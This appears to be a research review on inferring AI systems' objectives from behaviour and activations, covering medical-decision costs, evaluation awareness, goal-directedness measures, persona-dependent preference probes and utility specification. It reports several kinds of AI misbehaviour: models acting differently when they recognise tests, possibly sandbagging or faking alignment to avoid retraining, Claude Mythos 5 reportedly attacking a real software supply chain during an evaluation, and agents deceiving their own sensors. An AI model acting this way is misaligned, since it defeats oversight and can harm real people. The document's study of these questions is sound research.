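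In an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result, but a difference between the tasks could explain it. Completing the transfer directly produces the outcome the model prefers, whereas writing a better essay does so only if the essay wins a competition and the sponsor keeps its promise.

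*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' answers to direct questions to estimate the weight they give to their own payoff, their partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It then predicts the outcomes of strategic games from these estimates. The comparison covers only the final round, when there are no later moves to plan for, so poor planning could not explain a mismatch. The predictions still differed from the actual outcomes, most consistently for the model's own monetary payoff.

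### Costs inferred from medical decisions

Researchers can infer a model's preferences from decisions it makes in the area they care about, instead of asking it what it prefers. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this with four kinds of medical case: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. In each case, a model could diagnose the patient as ill or healthy, or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, the model estimated the probability that the patient was ill. The researchers then looked for the penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the model's decisions, given these probabilities.

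Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. If the probability of illness is p, the expected costs are:

- 1 − p for diagnosing the patient as ill
- 4p for diagnosing the patient as healthy
- 0.5 for deferring

The decision with the lowest expected penalty is "healthy" when the probability of illness, p, is below 12.5%, "defer" when it is between 12.5% and 50%, and "ill" when it is above 50%. An observer who sees the model switch at these two points can calculate the penalties, setting the penalty for a false diagnosis of illness at 1. At 50%, "ill" and "defer" must have the same expected penalty, so the penalty for deferring is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. At 12.5%, "healthy" must also have an expected penalty of 0.5, so the penalty for a missed illness is 0.5 / 0.125 = 4. Real decisions are noisier, so Yamin and colleagues used the Boltzmann rule for noisy choices,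 under which an observer can infer only the ratios between the penalties.

The researchers also asked each model how many times worse it would rate missing an illness than raising a false alarm. Every model gave a higher ratio than the one inferred from its decisions. The next table shows how often a model's decision was the best one under each ratio.

| Model | Self-reported costs | Inferred costs, ordinary prompt | Inferred costs, true probability in the prompt |
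|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The inferred costs have an advantage in this comparison because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit the decisions. Some models also deferred nearly every time in some of the medical areas. A very low cost of deferring would match almost all those decisions while revealing little about how the model weighs the two kinds of error. Even so, the self-reports did badly. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's self-reports matched less than a third of its decisions, which is worse than choosing among the three options at random.

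Yamin and colleagues next told the models which costs to use. The costs inferred from the models' new decisions usually moved towards the stated costs, but some overshot them and others moved away. GPT-5's inferred costs moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

The inferred costs still helped predict how much a model would benefit from such an instruction. Yamin and colleagues simulated an agent that kept the model's probabilities but adopted the requested costs. The simulated reduction in losses correlated at 0.56 with the actual reduction. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they instead used the costs inferred from the model's decisions after the instruction. This suggests that most of the prediction error arose because models did not fully adopt the requested costs, although the second simulation had an advantage because it used the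 same decisions whose effects it was meant to predict.

Yamin and colleagues told the models the true probability of illness. If an agent combines separate beliefs and costs, this should improve its beliefs and leave its costs unchanged. Predictions based on that assumption had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual reductions in losses, compared with 0.75 when the costs were allowed to change too. The models deferred less when the prompt included a probability, as if their cost of deferring had risen. A cost function can therefore describe a model's decisions very well under one prompt and predict them poorly under another.

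### Tests that a model recognises

Developers who test a model before release also rely on its behaviour in the test to predict its behaviour in deployment, meaning real use. If the model can tell the two apart, the test shows only how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. As in the previous sections, the observer doesn't know what the agent believes, in this case about whether it is in a test.

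A model may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes the concern that a model might deliberately do badly on tests, or pretend to share its developers' aims, to get released or avoid retraining. Its behaviour could also change without any such plan, because test prompts resemble different parts of its training data than ordinary prompts do.

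Recent models often recognise tests. In one study of sabotage, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested could reliably tell the study's scenarios from deployment data when asked. Models that can do this when asked may not do it unprompted, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 apparently often does. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one AISI test before its release in November 2026, the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

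Anthropic's system card for the model, a report on its abilities and risks, gives a different measure. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge found internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these numbers and objects that the card gives little information about whether the effect made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the figure to correct the test results.

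Some evaluators have given a test little weight when the model showed high awareness of being tested. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, saw so much of this awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

An agent's awareness that it may be in a test can bias the results in either direction. Suppose three agents could each save time by taking a forbidden shortcut that would harm someone in real life. Each values the time saved at 1 unit of utility and assigns probability q to being in a test, but they object to the shortcut for different reasons. The first expects developers to retrain it if it takes the shortcut in a test, which would lower its utility by 5. The second loses 10 if it harms a real person. The third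 loses 2 whenever it breaks a rule.

| What the agent objects to | Expected value of the shortcut | In a test, q = 0.96 | In deployment, q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1 − 5q | −3.8: refuses | 0.75: takes it |
| Harming real people | 1 − 10(1 − q) | 0.6: takes it | −8.5: refuses |
| Breaking rules | 1 − 2 | −1: refuses | −1: refuses |

The test makes the second agent look the most dangerous, although only the first would cause harm in deployment. It also does not distinguish the first agent from the third. Repeating the test would help only if the new version changed what the agents believed about their situation.

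This problem arose in practice in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attempted a software supply chain attack during one of AISI's tests of hacking ability. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The targets were real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications.

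That reasoning would fit the second agent, which does no harm when it believes that people are real. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Either its belief changed between answering and acting, or the belief did not determine its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

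Better behaviour in later models is also hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Either cause would lower the rate of attacks in the same test.

### A stable objective or a changing one

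All three agents in the table have fixed utility functions. The first two act differently in a test and in deployment because their beliefs differ between the two settings, just as someone with fixed tastes carries an umbrella only when they expect rain. A fourth agent might instead change its objective, preferring to follow rules whenever it recognises a test and to save time otherwise. Its behaviour would match the first agent's in both columns.

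An experimenter could try to tell these two agents apart by changing the consequences of a test while keeping it recognisable as a test. If the first agent learns that nobody will retrain it whatever it does, the shortcut is worth 1, so the agent should take it. The fourth agent should still refuse, because it follows rules in tests for their own sake. This works only if the agent believes what the experimenter tells it, the same difficulty as with the sponsor in the writing competition.

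To predict what the first agent will do in a new situation, someone who knows its utility function needs to find out only what it believes there. For the fourth agent, they also need to know what makes its objective switch, including whether anything besides a test does. One could give the fourth agent a single utility function by including in each outcome whether the agent is being tested, as earlier sections did with a robot's battery level and mode. But observing the agent in tests would still not show what it prefers outside them.

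Yamin and colleagues found that the costs inferred from a model's medical decisions changed even when the probability they added to the prompt was the model's own earlier estimate. This estimate gave the model no new information about the patient, so an agent with stable costs that had reported its true belief should have made the same decisions as before. Two explanations are hard to tell apart. Seeing the number may have changed the model's costs, or its costs may have stayed the same but, without a number in the prompt, it acted on a different probability from the one it had reported.

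With the costs in the earlier example, a model that reports a 60% chance of illness should diagnose the patient as ill. If it was acting on a probability of 40% instead, it would defer, then switch to diagnosing illness once the prompt told it to use 60%. An observer who took the reported figure at face value would conclude that the model's cost of deferring had risen. Yamin and colleagues tested the effect of random errors in the reported probabilities and found that shifting beliefs by about 10% changed the typical cost ratios under the ordinary prompt by no more than 2.5%. But a consistent difference between the probability a model reports and the one it acts on would not cancel out over many cases, as random errors tend to.

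## Can an agent's objective be read from its internal workings?

Researchers can read some of a language model's preferences from its internal activity, and in one model they have reversed its choices by altering that activity. However, these preferences change with the persona the model adopts. The results so far suggest that a model's personas share some of the internal mechanisms behind their preferences but don't all have the same preferences.

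It helps to know whether a system pursues any objective before asking what that objective is. Researchers have tried to measure this from both the system's behaviour and its internal workings.

### Scoring goal-directedness

Since some utility function fits any system, a more useful question is how much a given function helps to predict what the system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares two forecasts of a system's actions. The first assumes that the system pursues the utility function with some degree of reliability β, under a noisy decision rule like those in earlier sections. The second is a random guess. For one decision among n actions,

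MEG = the largest value, over all β, of the average of ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n),

where π_β(a | s) is the probability that the first forecast gives to the action a that the system takes in situation s. For a series of decisions, one adds up the differences before choosing β.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and then moves one way. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The forecast fits best when β is ln 2, because it then gives the same 80% probability. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, while a random guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG.

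| Chance of going towards the cheese | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | −∞ | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they think neither pattern is likely to be an accident, though they note that one could give the mouse that runs away a negative score instead. Changing the unit or zero point of the utility function doesn't change the MEG score. The score is always zero for a utility function that the system cannot affect.

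An observer who does not know the utility function can try a class of functions and keep the highest goal-directedness score. As with the twitching robot, the choice of class matters. If the functions can rank the system's own actions, every system that never acts at random gets the maximum score. A language model's actions are the text it writes, so measuring its goal-directedness towards that text would reveal little.

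Even a sensible class of utility functions can favour the wrong goal. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues widened a simulated agent's goal from one square of a grid to as many as four. The score for the agent's true reward function fell, because more policies would now reach the goal by luck. The score for the best-fitting function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those had any value. They also prove that if a system can influence an outcome only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for that step as for the outcome, so researchers could mistake a means for the goal.

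MEG also depends on where the system spends its time. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of an environment and so get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a network's internal workings might avoid this problem and show which variables its goals concern, but in 2024 they considered such methods too immature.

Xu and Rivera (2024) made an early attempt in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They consider two ways of generating a policy. The first picks a reward function at random and finds a nearly optimal policy for it, and the second picks the policy itself at random. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the first method divided by its probability under the second. If the two methods are equally likely to be used, this ratio equals q/(1 − q), where q is the probability that the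 policy came from the first method, so a policy with q = 0.8 would score 4. A classifier can learn to estimate q from examples.

A stricter version compares policies for ordinary rewards with policies for *sparse* rewards, which are given in only a few states and so require more planning. To imitate this difference in language models, Xu and Rivera trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. For some copies, training corrected only one randomly chosen token (a word or piece of a word) in each text, and for others it corrected every token. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups of copies by their *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input.

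The classifier also worked on copies trained on a different set of maths problems. It ranked those trained on one token per text as the most sparsely trained, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then those trained on all tokens. This shows only that the training method left a detectable trace. A model trained on one token per text does not necessarily pursue goals more than the others do, and Xu and Rivera acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for checking such a classifier. The classifier also would not reveal what the goal was.

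### Is there an objective measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither approach can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a maze contains no cheese, so every route is equally good for getting cheese. A mouse that wanders at random therefore does as well as one that searches. They conclude that MacDermott and colleagues' definition counts any agent as directed towards things it cannot influence.

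The formula gives a score of zero in this case. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that maze, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed there. This objection is weak if MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, as MacDermott and colleagues intend. An empty maze provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese, but an experimenter can add cheese and observe what the mouse does. A harder case is a mouse that wants the cheese but can't work out how to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard note that Everitt and colleagues partly address this by first measuring a system's abilities, then comparing its behaviour with the best those abilities allow.

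Another objection is that a goal can always be described in more detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. An experimenter could distinguish some of these goals by offering the mouse a different piece or another food, but finer distinctions would remain. The same limit appeared earlier for reward functions, where each new environment ruled out some candidates and left others. An observer therefore can't expect to find one exact goal, but many candidates will still be wrong.

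Looking inside the system is difficult too, because two systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. For example, if a mouse found cheese by looking for something yellow, nothing inside it would represent cheese itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested the first of these difficulties by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and it did no better than chance. However, running the networks on a few examples from each task would presumably be enough to tell most of them apart. The result shows that it is hard to identify a network's task from its raw weights, partly because networks can perform the same computation with their units in a different order.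 It does not show that activations, which Xu and Rivera used, are equally uninformative.

They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the observer's model of it, not an underlying property of the system. They add that the calculations become impractical when several agents respond to one another, as when two mice compete for the cheese. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations, but they accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

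The arguments support this milder position. MEG can be calculated only after someone chooses the variables, the environment and the decision rule, but two researchers who make the same choices will get the same number. Utilities also depend on a choice of unit and zero point, yet they still yield predictions that can turn out wrong.

### Judging an agent by its own map

An agent that fails to reach its goal may be pursuing it with mistaken beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such beliefs inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a square grid and had to move to a goal one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from open floors to mazes.

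The behavioural evidence alone was mixed. The model chose a best move every time on open grids but only 67% of the time in the most complex mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring certain directions. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it always succeeded. But when the key opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

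To find out how the model represented the grid internally, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that reads the model's activations. Given the activations from just before the model began to reason and the coordinates of one square, the probe predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produced a map. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. Its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were, on average, within two steps of the true positions, even on the largest grids.

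Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with what the model did.

| Squares per side | Moves that were best on the true grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes on the true grid that were best moves on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
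| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the model's mistakes were sensible moves according to its own map. These mistakes seem to result from a wrong belief about the grid rather than a weak or missing goal.

The table also gives a reason for caution, because on the largest grids the decoded map justified almost exactly the same share of moves as the true grid. So for every mistake it explained, it made about one correct move look like a mistake. On the smallest grids it justified a considerably smaller share than the true grid. Arghal and colleagues think this is because the probe has to pick a single position each for the agent and the goal when the model's representation is blurred. When they allowed several likely positions, the decoded maps explained more moves than the true grid, but some increase was inevitable because more moves then counted as best.

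It is also unclear whether the model uses the map that the probe reads. The researchers replaced some activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the text positions where the probe had read the map, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer.

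After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy in reading the map also fell from about 75% to 60%, while a second probe's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%. What researchers find inside a model can therefore depend on when they look. Since the prompt told the model its goal, the experiment tested how well the model pursued a known goal and did not try to discover an unknown one.

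### A direction that tracks preferences

An experiment from the first section comes closer to finding an unknown objective. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* fitted utilities to Gemma-3-27B's choices between tasks, such as writing a story or solving a maths problem, and also looked for those utilities in the model's activations. The paper repeated much of the work on a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B.

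They used a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted utility = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations at the end of the user's message, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. They chose w and b to match the fitted utilities of 4,000 tasks. On tasks it had not seen, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the fitted utilities for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training, the correlations for that topic's tasks were still 0.83 and 0.87 on average.

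A probe could predict the utilities well from the type of task alone, without detecting any preference. To check this, the researchers trained another probe on the output of a separate program that encodes only the content of a text. This second probe predicted the utilities less accurately. They also changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. Telling the model "you adore cheese" raised the original probe's scores for tasks about cheese, and across many such instructions the changes in score closely matched the changes in the model's choices.

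They next tested whether w, which they call the preference vector, could control choices. While Gemma read a pair of tasks, they added a small multiple of w to its activations for the first task and subtracted it from those for the second, or did the reverse. With the largest changes they report, about 6% of the activations' usual size, Gemma picked the first task 99% of the time when w was added to it and 1% of the time when w was subtracted. Changes of the same size in a random direction had no effect.

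This shows that the preference vector can determine Gemma's choices, but the model can also choose without it. When the researchers removed the direction w from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same, so other directions must carry enough information for the model to make its usual choice. In a small trial of the same kind of intervention on Qwen, changes of about the same size shifted the chance of choosing a task by at most six percentage points, and much larger ones shifted it by no more than 17. Yet the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's, so a quantity can be easy to read from a model without being an effective way to control it.

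### The same direction under another persona

The researchers took 500 harmful tasks and wrote a harmless version of each. They put a response that carried out the task into each conversation, then calculated how much higher the probe scored the harmful version than the harmless one. They did this first with Gemma as its default assistant and then with a prompt that gave it an evil persona.

| Average score for harmful minus harmless | Default assistant | Evil persona |
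|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text's content alone | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The probe was trained only on the assistant's choices, but under the evil persona it rated the harmful tasks higher. The conversation's content does not seem to explain the reversal, since a probe with access only to that content still rated the harmless tasks higher. A clean reversal appeared only in Gemma. In Qwen, the gap shrank, but the harmless tasks still scored higher.

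Other personas gave similar results. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that only reported the assistant's preferences should have done worse than chance. The probe's predictions instead had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's utilities. The researchers trained a probe on each of seven personas, including the assistant, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would predict. Adding and subtracting the assistant's preference vector also shifted the choices of all six other personas, from about 5% to 95% on average.

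The researchers could use the vector to make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, which goes against its persona prompt. This suggests that the vector does more than make the model follow that prompt more closely.

The sharing is only partial, since each probe's predictions leaned towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on. It may also depend on how the model acquires a persona. When the researchers trained Qwen further to give it a sadistic persona, probes trained on the sadist or the assistant almost entirely failed to predict the other persona's utilities, with correlations of −0.10 and +0.05. Probes did transfer to characters that other researchers had trained into a small Llama model, so further training does not always prevent sharing. Qwen, the larger model, may have enough capacity to keep its personas' preferences separate.

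The researchers also looked for preferences common to all the personas. If a single agent with the assistant's preferences were behind every persona, the probes' predictions should lean towards those preferences even when neither the probe nor the persona it was applied to had anything to do with the assistant. They leaned that way slightly, but no more than towards the preferences of several other personas, such as a mathematician. This is evidence against a single agent with the assistant's preferences, but the test might have missed a hidden agent that cared about something other than these everyday tasks.

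A delivery robot could work in much the same way. Suppose it has one routine that always picks the option with the highest stored number, and a switch that loads one list of numbers for courier mode and another for cleaning mode. An engineer who found the routine would know how the robot chooses and could control its choices by changing the numbers. But finding the routine in courier mode would not reveal what the robot prefers in cleaning mode.

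Probing is not implementation invariant, because another network could make the same choices without having such a direction. Probing still requires an assumption about rationality, because the researchers identified w from the model's choices. Someone who thought the model chose what it liked least could reverse the sign of w.

### Weights, conversation or persona?

Gemma's utilities differed across the prompted personas, even though its weights stayed the same. Anyone who assigns a utility function to a language model therefore has to decide whether the preferences belong to the model or to the persona.

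The weights are an obvious place to look for an agent's objective, because they are what developers train and release, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models first learn to simulate many characters from text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper describes a range of views about what lies behind this character. At one end is the "masked shoggoth", an outer agent that uses the Assistant as a puppet for its own ends. In that case the weights have preferences of their own, which the Assistant's choices might conceal. At the other end, the network is like a neutral operating system that runs a simulation in which the Assistant lives, and the weights have no preferences of their own.

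*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports three objections to treating the model as the one with the preferences. The objections are that the model is an abstract mathematical function, that it does not change during a conversation, and that it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs and desires describes it. Beckmann and Butlin also took part in the experiments on Gemma and Qwen. One could still give the model a single utility function by including the persona in each outcome, but, as with the robot's modes, choices made within each persona would not show which persona the model would prefer.

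The computer that runs the model is a less promising candidate, because successive parts of one conversation may run in different data centres and a single processor may handle many conversations at once.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users interact with "quasi-agents", which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires and exist as virtual entities tied to the thread of a conversation. This fits the fact that an aim can be specific to one conversation. If a user asks for help in winning a negotiation, the model will pursue that aim only in that conversation.

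The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, so the impression of a lasting partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that models also keep the results of earlier processing. For each token, a model stores information it can use when producing later ones. When Anthropic's Claude wrote a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", researchers found that it had represented the word "rabbit" before starting the next line, and that this representation guided its choice of the words leading up to the rhyme.

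This reply also bears on whether the same entity continues when a company switches models mid-conversation. Chalmers would say it does, because the new model takes over the thread. Beckmann and Butlin think a new entity begins, since the new model has to reprocess the transcript with its own weights and might plan a different rhyme.

Attributing preferences to the conversation is less convincing when the model's character changes partway through. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which a user gradually led a model, Qwen 3 32B, to speak as a conscious being with values unlike the assistant's. If the conversation has the preferences, a single agent changed its mind about almost everything. They therefore propose two more candidates for the individual that has the preferences. The first is each stretch of a conversation with one persona. The second is the set of mechanisms in the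 model that produce a given persona, so every conversation with the default assistant involves the same individual.

Both views require personas to be more than passing roles, and there is some evidence that they are. When Lu and colleagues asked three models to play 275 roles, a few dimensions accounted for most of the differences between the resulting activations, with four accounting for 70% in Gemma 2 27B. Separate groups have also found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code or giving bad medical advice, can produce a broadly "evil" character. But evidence that personas have clear boundaries is still limited, and without such boundaries any division between individuals would be arbitrary.

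People can also survive a change of personality. Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain, is usually regarded as the same man afterwards. A language model's new persona can likewise draw on what came before, since the stored information covers the whole conversation. Beckmann and Butlin see this as a real drawback of treating each stretch of the conversation as a separate individual. They reply that Gage kept the same body, and that a language model has nothing equivalent to settle whether it is still the same individual.

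In a small experiment, after Qwen had taken on the conscious persona, researchers edited the stored activations from its earlier replies without changing the text of the conversation. Before the edit, Qwen answered "who are you?" by calling itself a "ghost in the machine" in ten out of ten trials. Afterwards, it called itself a language model every time. The persona therefore depends partly on information in the stored activations, as well as on the weights.

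Beckmann and Butlin do not choose between the conversation and their two persona views. The way researchers measure utilities favours assigning them to the persona across conversations, at least for general preferences. Each choice between two tasks usually comes from a fresh conversation, so a fitted utility function combines thousands of conversations and describes no single one. It predicts well as long as the persona stays the same. When the researchers told Gemma "You are a helpful assistant", its utilities had a correlation of 0.975 with those it showed without a persona prompt. To give a single long conversation its own utility function, researchers would need to return to the same point in it many times, ask a different question each time, and check whether the answers differed from those in other conversations with the same persona.

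## What follows for specifying and checking an AI system's objective?

Nobody can yet write down an objective, train a capable AI system on it, and confirm that the system has adopted it. Developers of language models mostly train them to have a certain character and principles instead of specifying a utility function. Auditors can narrow down what a system pursues only by assuming a decision rule, and only for the kinds of situations they test.

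### Objectives over observations

An objective is easiest to program when it ranks a system's observations, because the designers know in advance what form those observations will take. But a delivery robot whose objective favors camera images of delivered parcels may learn to produce those images without delivering the parcels.

Ring and Orseau analysed this problem in 2011 using an imaginary device called a *delusion box*. Hibbard (2012) sets out their argument in *Model-based Utility Functions*. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program d that alters what it observes. If the true observation is o, the agent receives d(o). It can choose a d that always shows the maximum reward, whatever is really happening.

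Suppose the box guarantees a reward of 1 per step if it exists, and the agent would otherwise earn an average of r, which is less than 1. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the box existing. Trying to use the box is worth at least P. Ignoring it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), since the agent might earn as much as 1 in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore certain to be better once

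P > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.8, the agent will use the box once it is more than 83% sure that the box exists. If the box exists, exploring can bring the agent as close to certainty as it needs.

Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs. The arguments cover agents that seek rewards, agents that seek a goal defined by what they observe, and agents that try to predict their next observation. An agent that seeks knowledge would not consistently use the box, presumably because it learns little from observations it has programmed itself. But most jobs people want done involve more than acquiring knowledge.

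An agent that uses the box can have stable preferences over the wrong things, just as the robot did when it valued entries in its own log.

### Objectives over a learned model

Hibbard proposes calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, favouring simple models that make its history probable. It then assigns utility to what the model implies about things it cannot observe directly, such as where a parcel is. If q is the model and z is one possible history of these hidden conditions, the utility of the agent's own history h is

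u(h) = the sum, over all z, of P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

Suppose a delivered parcel has utility 1 and an undelivered one 0. If the robot carries the parcel to the desk, its model might assign a 95% chance that the parcel is there, for an expected utility of 0.95. If the robot stays in the parcel room and makes its camera show a parcel on the desk, the picture is no evidence of delivery, because it would look the same wherever the parcel was. The model might then assign a 1% chance, for an expected utility of 0.01. The model can distinguish these cases only because it uses the robot's actions as well as its observations.

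More elaborate tricks would also fail on average, as long as the model stays fixed. Before the robot looks, its current estimate equals the average of its possible later estimates, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. An action that does not move the parcel therefore cannot raise the expected utility. This reasoning does not hold if the robot can corrupt the model. Hibbard proves, however, that under some common assumptions an agent would decline a chance to change its utility function.

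Hibbard supports the proposal with two examples and does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The proposal also requires designers to describe "parcel" and "desk", perhaps in words or pictures, before the agent has learned its model. The agent must then find the parts of its model that match the descriptions. If it finds no match, it fails or keeps searching, and if it picks the wrong match, it will pursue the wrong thing. The physical world falls between chess, where designers can avoid this problem by programming a complete model from the start, and a completely unknown environment, where they could not write an objective of this kind at all.

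Developers usually want an agent's objective to be about the outside world. But an agent can act only on what it believes about the world, so the closest they can get is an objective defined over its model of the world. That objective works as intended only if the model is accurate and its parts correspond to the things the developers had in mind.

### When the model changes

Learning can also remove the concepts that an objective refers to. De Blanc (2011) explores this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, where an *ontology* means the states and objects in an agent's model. Suppose designers give an agent that knows only classical physics the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and they define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so its utility function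 would no longer apply to anything.

An objective defined over observations avoids this crisis because the agent can keep the same sensors when its model changes. But de Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about changes in the world, and an agent may manipulate any signal that stands in for those changes.

De Blanc instead suggests translating each state of the new model into states of the old one, then applying the original utility function. A computer searches for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

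In a small test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. The best translation from ten runs of the search was:

| Location in the new model | Location in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
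| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

Only new location 5 gets a utility of 1, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as its designers would presumably want.

Other goals would be harder to translate. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand at old location 3, which was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right. In the longer corridor, location 3 is two steps from the left end, but location 4 is one step from the right. The translation gives location 4 a utility of 1 and location 3 about 0.5, so the agent would go to location 4. If the designer had meant "two steps from the left end", this would be a mistake, but nothing in the original utility function could have prevented it.

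De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the calculations become impractical when there are many.

### Objectives over actions

Developers can avoid some of these problems by ranking a system's actions. In 2025 and 2026, AI safety writers argued that useful agents do not need to rank whole states of the world. A chess program, for example, chooses only among legal moves. It plays far better than any human but never tries to win by distracting its opponent.

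A company could apply the same idea to a trading agent. It would need a reference trader that seeks only profit and a test of whether a trade is legal. The agent gets the highest utility if it copies every legal trade the reference trader would make and makes no trade whenever the reference trader would break the law. The agent maximises a utility function, so money pumps cannot exploit it, but it gains no utility by breaking the law for a larger profit. As with the twitching robot, the company would have to score complete histories rather than single steps.

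Unlike the twitching robot's utility function, the trading agent's is informative, because the company chooses the rule before it sees the behaviour.

Training an agent to follow such a rule may be expensive. A company knows its profit at the end of each day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The company could train an unrestricted trader, then train a second agent to imitate only its legal trades. This might roughly double the cost of training, and the first trader could do harm before the second agent was ready.

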